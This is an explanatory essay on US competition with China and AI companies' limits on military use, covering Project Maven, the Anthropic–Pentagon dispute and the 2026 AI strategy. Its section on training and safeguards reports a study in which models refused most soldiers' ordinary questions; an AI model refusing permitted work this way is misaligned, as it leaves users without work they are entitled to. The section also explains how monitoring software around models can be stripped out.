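# Competition with China and AI companies' limits on military use of their models

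## The two positions and how AI models reach the US military

The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, buys its most capable artificial intelligence from private companies. The products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can summarize documents, answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models of the day frontier models. Four American companies have signed agreements to supply them to the Pentagon: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok).

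A vendor is a company that supplies a model to the government, directly or through a contractor. Its contract usually includes a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and some usage policies forbid things that the law permits. For example, a Pentagon agency's lawyers might conclude that it may run a model over a large commercial database of Americans' movements, even though the vendor's policy forbids it. The two positions disagree about whether a vendor may forbid the Pentagon a lawful use of its model while China arms itself with AI. Google faced an early version of this question in 2018, when it withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI program. The question became urgent in 2026, after the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits.

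### The case against vendor limits

Democracies put their armed forces under officials whom voters can remove, and voters do not choose an AI company's directors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says in Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". Any list of forbidden uses is also bound to be wrong in some cases. Michael complained in Pirate Wires that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department",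 and an officer who runs into an unforeseen exception during an attack has no time to call the vendor's lawyers. Competition with China makes every such delay more harmful. Michael wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles because rivals like China could build the same, and a story carried by SecurityWeek quotes him as needing "a reliable, steady partner" for the work. The Chinese government does not have to bargain with companies in this way. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese technology companies stopped pushing back against their security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. The argument also does not depend on who is president. A writer in Lawfare asks whether some future president shouldn't be able to stop doing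 business with xAI if it refused to support asylum processing.

### The case for vendor limits

Companies choose what they sell. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". The Pentagon is just as free to reject the terms and buy elsewhere, which Anthropic calls the department's "prerogative". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time", and that when an agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, the vendor's usage policy is the default. The stronger reasons for limits concern AI itself. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer may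 not have seen. Surveillance law also developed under practical limits that AI removes. *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, gives an example: an agency with a few linguists must pick whose calls to listen to, while a model that handles every dialect at once can listen to one more person at almost no extra cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the law has not "caught up" with some of these concerns. The government also interprets for itself, in the moment, what "lawful" means, as Tillipman observes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). If the freedom to refuse is part of what separates American companies from Chinese ones, abolishing it is a poor way to compete with China.

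*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, an article in Tech Policy Press, treats the dispute as a fairly ordinary procurement disagreement. A buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can usually find another seller, but the military has few alternatives here because few companies make frontier models and fewer still have had them running on classified networks. A vendor's refusal also has very different effects depending on whose computers the model runs on.

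### From the vendor to the military user

A trained model is a very large file of numbers together with the software that runs it. The public uses it over the internet, and it runs in a data center that the vendor or a cloud company operates. People who handle classified information work on separate, closed networks, so someone has to install the model there.

Claude's route to the military ran through a partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced with Amazon Web Services in November 2024. Anthropic supplied the model and Amazon supplied the cloud. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, supplied its AI Platform (AIP), the program through which people would use the model. It also hosted the system in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which OODA Loop explains is the Pentagon's standard for systems that hold information up to "secret", one step below top secret. Few companies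 hold this accreditation, which is one reason AI models reach the military through contractors. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms that had already mastered the government's contracting rules had a head start.

AIP in turn sits inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, which grew out of Project Maven. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the arrangement in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An analyst works at a map that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, and can use AIP to ask questions in plain language, which a language model answers. Palantir's commercial customers can pick that model from a catalog, but the choice is much narrower on classified networks, where Anthropic was the first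 frontier company to make its models available. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military. An officer who consults a model through it is therefore relying on two products the military doesn't own, the model and Palantir's software.

The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Anthropic model before anyone may use it in operations. Since March 2025, military users have worked with Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers and that can run in top secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

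The Pentagon also deals with the vendors directly. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for "agentic" tools, or AI that carries out multi-step work by itself. The announcement also listed ways staff could already use commercial models, including an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the office did not specify what missions the new work would serve.

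The $200 million is a ceiling, and at least one of the four agreements stayed far below it. OpenAI won its award a month before the joint announcement, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense (2025). At the end of March 2026, the contract record at HigherGov, a site that compiles federal spending data, still showed about $2 million, one percent of the ceiling. The end date had been moved back to June 2027.

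The legal form of these agreements matters more for the argument than their size. They are "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, so the two sides negotiate the terms. A vendor can write in limits and the Pentagon can insist on broad rights, but neither gets those terms by default. A vendor's direct agreement with the Pentagon also may not govern how its model is used in the field. Tillipman notes that when the military gets a model through a contractor such as Palantir, some of the terms may be in a separate commercial contract between the contractor and the vendor, with different rights and remedies.

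### Training, safeguards and usage policy

A vendor can place a limit in the model's training, in software around the model, or in the contract.

The earliest limits come from training. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to behave in certain ways, including declining some requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often models refuse soldiers' questions. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of them outright. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and dodged another 12.8%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most, at two thirds. These figures should be discounted somewhat because the veterans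 picked questions that were likely to trigger refusals, the models were public versions from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models of its own. Still, the results show that training is a crude way to set limits. A model can refuse to tell a soldier how terrorists operate, even when the soldier is asking in order to defend against them and no contract requires the refusal. Developers can loosen these limits for a particular customer, and Anthropic advertises in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that its government versions "refuse less" when they handle classified material.

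Safeguards are technical limits that include trained refusals and separate software that monitors the model's traffic. This software scores each request for risk, and on commercial services it can intervene while the user is typing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies to 12.8% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute those replies to this kind of software, which they consider much easier to remove than trained behavior. Claude Gov retains only a weak version, which cannot block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

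Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

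### What a vendor can enforce after delivery

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military. *The Guardian* reported in August that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this. In September, after a review found evidence supporting parts of the report, the company switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It could do so because the services ran on its own machines.

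Even so, Microsoft had only a partial view, because it does not read customers' content in such inquiries and worked from its own business records. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that the company could not have obtained itself. It is also unclear whether the step hurt the Israeli military. An Israeli security official said that it did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces, in an Associated Press story that ran as Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft would not say how it would keep the work from moving to one of the military's hundreds of other subscriptions.

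A vendor has much less control over its model on a classified network that somebody else runs. Once Claude is deployed there, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down; the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed. The model keeps its trained behavior, but the vendor can change that behavior only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests before use. The usage policy is still contractually binding, and if the vendor somehow learns of a breach, it can start a dispute or end the contract. Tillipman expects a dispute to take months or years. Ending the contract withdraws the whole product after the damage is done.

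A vendor can police its limits in real time only where it runs the model itself and controls the monitoring software. This weakens claims on both sides. The fear that a company might switch off a model in mid-battle is reasonable for a service on the company's own cloud, but has little basis for a copy on a closed network. A vendor that hands over such a copy also cannot check whether it is keeping a public promise that nobody will misuse the model.

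### Three kinds of trust

People on both sides say that the argument is about trust, and they mean different things by the word.

- Trust in the military's judgement is confidence that officials will choose uses that are lawful and wise: for example, that an agency with a tool for finding foreign spies will not turn it on protesters.
- The military's trust in a vendor is confidence that the supplier will deliver what it sold and stay out of operations: for example, that no executive will cut off a unit because the company dislikes the war.
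- Trust in the model's reliability is confidence that the model will do what its user asks: for example, that it will not label a school bus as a missile launcher.

A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer may think highly of American officers and still refuse to let a model run a fully autonomous weapon because the model makes too many mistakes. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Officers may take the refusal as an insult to their judgement, although the engineer is objecting to the model's error rate. A general may admire the same model but not want to work with the company that made it.

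Each question also calls for different evidence. Testing helps to settle questions of reliability, and both sides have done some. The developer knows how the model behaves in general, while the Pentagon can try it on military tasks that the developer never sees. Whether to trust a vendor depends a good deal on who runs the computers and who can change what. Trust in the military's judgement rests on laws, oversight and past conduct, and better technology does not create it. An example is mass domestic surveillance, the bulk collection or analysis of data about people in the United States without individual suspicion. A model that sorted such data without error would resolve every worry about reliability, but it would make people who distrust the government's intentions more worried.

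## Google, Project Maven and the first weapons pledge

By 2017 American drones were recording more video than the military could analyze. That April, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved Project Maven, a small team that would use AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. Work's longer-term concern was China. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, told The Wire China that Work believed China had spent ten years studying America's weaknesses in war and was starting to find ways around American firepower. He thought that nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the United States ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to do so next. But the software went first to places like Somalia and Afghanistan, because that was where the drones were flying.

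Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted Google more than any other company. Manson describes his efforts in an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor tried DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's AI research groups, without success, and ended up working with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google began work on computer vision algorithms, which find and label objects in images, and on a map display that Cukor hoped would become a "Google Earth for war".

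Maven's first algorithms performed poorly. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the team got some to Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The operators' opinion later improved slightly. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

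### The protest and the principles

Few people at Google knew about the contract until March 2018, when The Intercept and Gizmodo reported it. By April some 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). The count later passed 4,000, and some employees resigned. The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and renounce "warfare technology" altogether. Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, quote the letter's best-known line, that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signers objected to the military's work itself, so neither better software nor a promise of human oversight would have answered their objection.

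Officials presented Maven as help for overworked analysts. The employees correctly suspected that it would end up helping to choose targets. Manson found that the founders had targeting in mind from the start, although for several years they avoided the word even in internal discussions. Work conceded in Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official 'Alarmed' About Google Retreat From AI Plan* in June 2018 that the project "might wind up with us taking a shot", but insisted that it could easily save lives.

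Google's managers told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaks then showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defense work (The Intercept, 2019). On June 1, 2018, the company said it would let the contract expire the following March.

Six days later Google published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

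The wording left Google a lot of room for interpretation. An analyst might use software that labels a truck in a drone video to plan an attack, or to call one off because there are children nearby, so the software's principal purpose is hard to determine. The principles also referred to surveillance norms without naming them. Google alone would settle such questions, and it stated "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The pledge was a public statement, not a contract term, so Google could change it without anyone else's consent.

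### The charge that Google was helping China

Critics in Washington quickly connected the withdrawal with Google's business in China. On June 20, 2018, four Republican members of Congress and one Democrat wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the company's partnership with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that they considered a security threat. They wrote that they were disappointed that Google seemed "more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the U.S. military" (The Japan Times, 2018). Google confirmed that it worked with Huawei but said that Huawei got no special access to its users' data, according to MeriTalk.

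Work joined in the following week, saying that Google was indirectly helping China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through its ventures in the country, and that its employees had created a "moral hazard" by refusing work that could save lives. He seems to have taken the refusal personally. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* that his team had wanted an uncontroversial first project and had picked "the absolute least objectionable thing".

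At a Senate hearing in March 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that benefited the Chinese government. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, replied that he had not heard the word "refuse" but saw "a lack of willingness". General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called the benefit to the Chinese military indirect, then corrected himself and called it "more of a direct benefit", according to the transcript in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing "Direct Benefit" to China's Military* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019). A week later, Dunford said that a company doing business in China typically has to accept a Communist Party cell, and that its intellectual property reaches the military through the cell. Hawley quoted these remarks in a letter to Pichai, in which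 he also complained about Google's AI center in Beijing and its censored search project, Dragonfly.

President Trump tweeted that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S." Google answered, "We are not working with the Chinese military," and added that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Trump then met Pichai and tweeted that Pichai had said he was totally committed to the American military. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* covers the exchange.

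Google's denial was narrower than the accusation. Dunford had said that the Chinese military benefited from Google's work, which could be true even if Google never dealt with the military. But the accusers didn't produce much evidence. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told IEEE Spectrum that open sources offered no definitive proof that Google's activities had directly helped the Chinese military. But she thought the risk was real, since Google's current and potential partners included Fudan and Tsinghua universities, which take part in a national effort to turn civilian technology to military use. She also said the same worry applied to many other companies and universities. Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft all had research centers in China.

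Microsoft had a laboratory in China and also took on Maven work, which shows the flaw in the argument. If knowledge leaks to the PLA from an American laboratory in Beijing, renewing a contract to label drone footage for the Pentagon would not stop it. Closing Google's Beijing center would not have given Cukor any algorithms either. Hawley and Dunford had a fair question about research in China, but they used it mainly to make Google's refusal look disloyal. This may have worked, since Manson says that friction with China has pushed technology executives to change their position, helped by a "very deliberate effort" in the military and Congress to shame them.

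### What the military lost

Google's departure from Maven was less complete than either side made it sound. Its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and Maven kept using them afterwards while the startup Xnor.ai maintained them. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 and ended that work. Google also remained an indirect supplier. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in 2019 that an unnamed company taking over Maven work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

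Other companies took over the rest of the work. Carnevale writes in *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* that contract records found by the researcher Jack Poulson show Microsoft and Amazon taking on work. Cukor telephoned Palantir about the map display, which the company did not want to build at first because it preferred data analysis. He persuaded the company, and over six months it developed the pilot of what became Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

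One member of the Maven team thinks the change of supplier led to deaths. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, but the team member wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project's work on drone video. Nobody can check this claim, which assumes that Google's software would have been in use on that drone, that it would have recognized the civilians, and that the crew would have trusted it.

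Losing Google probably did not set Maven back much, given the project's other problems. Algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower against the green background of the Philippines, and later failed to recognize tanks in Ukraine. The military volunteers who labeled the training images did it so inconsistently that the team had to hire companies instead. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China, was very reluctant to use Maven for years, for reasons unrelated to Google's staff. Cukor lost the supplier he most wanted, and probably some time, but on the whole the Pentagon changed suppliers and kept the capability.

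It helped that the technology was fairly easy to replace. Before Maven began, one of Cukor's colleagues had paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on certain objects in drone video, and it impressed Work. A buyer who can get a usable prototype at that price does not depend on one company. Frontier models are much harder to replace, so the Maven case is weak evidence of what happens when one of the few companies that make them refuses.

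### OpenAI, Meta and Google change their rules

OpenAI changed its rules first. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Under the new version, users still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons", but the general ban on military use was gone, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI said at first that it had wanted a "clearer" document. A spokesperson later added that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI did not mention China in either explanation. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, noticed that the policy's emphasis had shifted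 from safety to compliance with the law. This was a large change, because much weapons development and warfare is lawful. By the end of the year OpenAI had agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, a weapons maker.

Meta, by contrast, gave competition with China as a reason for allowing military use of its models. It publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, and its terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 1, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that researchers at institutions under the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military question-answering tool on Llama anyway. Meta called this "unauthorized", but it had few ways to enforce its terms on a model that was already public. Days later, it opened Llama to American defense agencies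 and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote of a "global race for AI leadership" and warned that China was investing heavily to "leap ahead of the U.S."

The competition argument is more convincing here than it was against Google, because Meta's ban had restrained American contractors, who obey license terms, but not the PLA. However, the Chinese tool was probably of little use. Its makers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean".

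On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue. The announcement, *Responsible AI*, did not mention weapons or surveillance. In it, Demis Hassabis, Google's head of AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google said it would now weigh each project's benefits against its risks and stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2015, Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said that the terms of its sale to Google barred military and surveillance uses of its technology.

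Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, thought the update made sense given how important AI had become to the military. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, called it a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". Competition between companies probably contributed to the update, along with competition between countries. Google was an outlier by then, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had defense partners, and Microsoft and Amazon had sold to the Pentagon for years.

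These limits lasted while they cost the companies little revenue. Google gave up a $9 million contract in 2018, and OpenAI's ban dated from when the Pentagon was only beginning to explore language models. Five months after Google dropped its pledge, it won one of the Pentagon's awards worth up to $200 million. The strongest counterexample is JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which Google declined to compete for in October 2018, citing its new principles. Google gave up a real chance at a large contract, though it would have had to beat Amazon and Microsoft, and the Pentagon later cancelled it after Amazon challenged Microsoft's win in court.

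Google's employees had forced the first pledge, but by 2025 they had much less power to defend it. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2026, after word leaked that Google would soon let the military use Gemini on classified networks, nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the plan. Google went ahead and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

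## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy

OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their rules on military use in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting any such rules that forbid lawful uses. Hegseth set out the decision on January 9 in a six-page memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Three days later he presented the strategy in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas, where Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and xAI, introduced him.

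### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wants the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means redesigning how they plan and fight around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader and a first demonstration due within six months. Some concern office work, such as GenAI.mil, which gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Others come much closer to the uses that vendors restrict. Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting.

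Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment or give evidence for the comparison. AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what people intend. But in his speech, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, a similar sentence follows a complaint about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement between offices. If he meant the AI sense, he was deciding in advance, for every use, that delaying a model is more dangerous than using one that doesn't fully do what people intend.

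Because of this preference for speed, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must get vendors' newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat delivery within that time as a primary criterion when they choose a model. The Pentagon and the cloud providers would now have to finish their tests of each new version of Claude within those 30 days.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under Emil Michael's office can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, hiring and contracting, the approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network, and "test and evaluation and certification". He wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

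The most important order for vendors is near the end, in a paragraph on "responsible AI". Hegseth writes that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. In the same paragraph, he bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and calls for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days. Objectivity is a separate issue from usage limits, since a neutral model could still come with a ban on use in autonomous weapons.

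*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by Holland & Knight, a law firm that represents contractors, warned of "tension" with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI. It suggested that companies might need separate military and civilian products. Anthropic already had a separate military product, Claude Gov, which had been in use for months, but the company kept two limits on its use.

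### Where officials name China

The unclassified memo never mentions China. Hegseth writes of a "race", an "AI arms race", "adversaries" and "the enemy". The memo's classified annex may be more specific. His speech doesn't name China either. He said the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", but the only foreign places he named were Tehran and Caracas, which he described as cities American forces had reached unseen.

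Michael is much more direct. On February 26, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, a reporter asked him why the department would not promise in writing to keep Claude out of mass surveillance of Americans and final targeting decisions. He answered that the law and Pentagon policy already barred those uses, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He added, "We do have to be prepared for what China is doing", and said the Pentagon would therefore never promise a company in writing that it would not be able to defend itself (CBS News, *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). In a podcast the following week, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave the United States 90 seconds to respond (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

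According to the transcript of a May 19 subcommittee hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), members had heard "extensive testimony" on the challenges facing the country, including "China rapidly closing the gap in artificial intelligence".

Hegseth put less emphasis on a race when he discussed China directly. In May he went to Beijing with Trump, who talked with Xi Jinping about guardrails for AI. At the end of that month, according to The Daily Signal's *Hegseth* (2026), he told reporters in Singapore that "you wanna be able to set guardrails" and also keep an American advantage. He called this a "competing tension," which is absent from the January memo.

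The strategy is harder to check because it doesn't name the adversaries over whom it seeks a lead. If it named China, anyone could compare the two countries' forces, at least roughly. The contract term "any lawful use" is also broader than the threat that officials use to justify it, because it applies to a raid on Caracas and a domestic database search as well as a war with China.

### The race argument, premise by premise

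Neither Hegseth nor Michael has set the argument out in steps. Put together from what they and other officials have said, it runs roughly like this:

1. Military AI is a race.
2. China is close behind and accepts no comparable restraint.
3. Speed will decide who wins.
4. Limits set by vendors slow military operations down or endanger them.
5. So vendors may set no limits beyond the law.

Military AI is a race only if being first matters, which would be evident if a lead lasted long enough to win or deter a war. Hegseth expects a race "for the foreseeable future", so he does not seem to have an end point in mind. He also conceded in his speech that rivals can copy American inventions and "distill" American models, which means training new models on their answers. If copying is that easy, a lead of a few months is worth less than he suggests, although a country that stopped altogether would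 still fall behind.

The claim about China has two parts, that China is close and that it is unrestrained. Testing the first means comparing what each country's forces have fielded, not just what their laboratories have published, and testing the second means looking at the rules and habits of PLA commanders. A later section covers that evidence. On the first part, Hegseth himself writes of an American "lead". On the second, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a promise is easy to make and is weak evidence of what the PLA will do, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that China rejects all limits.

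Whether speed decides the race depends on what is done quickly. The best evidence would be cases in which forces that adopted AI quickly beat forces that adopted it carefully, and the war in Ukraine is probably the best place to look for them. A speaker at the May 19 hearing said that the time from innovation to battlefield use there had shrunk "from months to minutes", which is surely an exaggeration, but whoever adapts first does have a real advantage. But speed was not enough for Project Maven, whose team got algorithms to Somalia within a year, only for the operators there to disconnect them. Fast delivery helped only because the team could also hear complaints and improve the product. Hegseth asks for feedback from users "within days not years", and this may be the most useful kind of speed in the memo.

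Supporting the claim that vendor limits hurt operations requires an example of an operation that a limit delayed, or at least a likely future one that it would block. Michael's best example is an old contract. He told Pirate Wires that he found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's terms, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. No military could work for long under a rule like that. But by January 2026 Anthropic's policy was much looser, and the dispute that followed was about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

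His examples for those two limits are hypothetical. Besides the hypersonic missile, he described a swarm of hundreds of drones attacking a base at night, which only an automatic laser could stop. He said Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for both, although the company disputes parts of his version of the talks. Fox News reported that officials on both sides also indicated that the Pentagon was not currently contemplating fully autonomous weapons.

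If law and policy already forbid the uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid, the company's limits cannot slow down anything the military is now allowed to do. They would restrict the military only if the Pentagon later changed its policy. Michael seems to accept this, because his reason for refusing the limits was the need to prepare for the future. But that weakens the reassurance that existing policy is enough. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are a directive, not a statute, and Hegseth's memo lets the Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements without making an exception for those rules.

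Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because they show that limits have drawbacks, and a limit can be worth keeping despite its drawbacks. Officials add an argument about democracy. Michael said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that no single company may add rules of its own "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. This is a serious argument, and competition with China makes the question urgent, but the argument doesn't depend on China. If only elected governments should decide how armies use AI, that would be just as true if the United States had no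 rivals.

The premises can also support the opposite conclusion. Hegseth demands both "the latest and greatest AI models" and models without usage limits. When a leading vendor insists on a limit, the Pentagon has to give up one of the two. If speed decides the race, dropping a top model is a large sacrifice for removing a restriction on something the military does not yet do. A later section covers what the Pentagon lost by replacing Claude.

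### When restraint loses and when it pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the race argument holds. Suppose the United States and China can each deploy a fully autonomous weapon. The scores below are illustrative, and higher is better. Each country starts with 3 points, and the American score comes first in each cell.

Assume first that the weapon works. It gains its user 1 point and costs the rival 2.

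| The weapon works | China refrains | China uses it |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US uses it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States scores higher by using the weapon whether China refrains (4 rather than 3) or uses it (2 rather than 1). A country that holds back alone gets the lowest score. Hegseth and Michael describe this situation, in which a vendor that forbids the weapon harms its own country. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint (3 points each) to mutual use (2 each), so an agreement that each could verify would be better than the race. A promise by one American company can't produce that agreement, because it doesn't bind China.

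If the weapon is instead unreliable, it misses the enemy and hits friendly troops and civilians. Its user loses 2 points, and the rival is unaffected.

| The weapon is unreliable | China refrains | China uses it |
|---|---|---|
| US refrains | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| US uses it | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States gets 3 points by refraining from using the weapon and 1 by using it, whatever China does. It should therefore refrain even if China makes the mistake of deploying the weapon. A vendor that refuses to supply it does its country no harm and may save it from an error.

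Most real weapons fall somewhere in between. Suppose the weapon works, but its errors take *e* points from its user. If China refrains, the United States gets 4 − *e* by deploying the weapon and 3 by refraining. If China uses the weapon, the United States gets 2 − *e* by deploying and 1 by refraining. Either way, deployment leaves the United States better off only when *e* is less than 1. A government that cared only about its lead over China would accept errors of up to 3 points, because the weapon also takes 2 points from China. So part of the disagreement may be about how much harm to its own side a country should accept in order to stay ahead.

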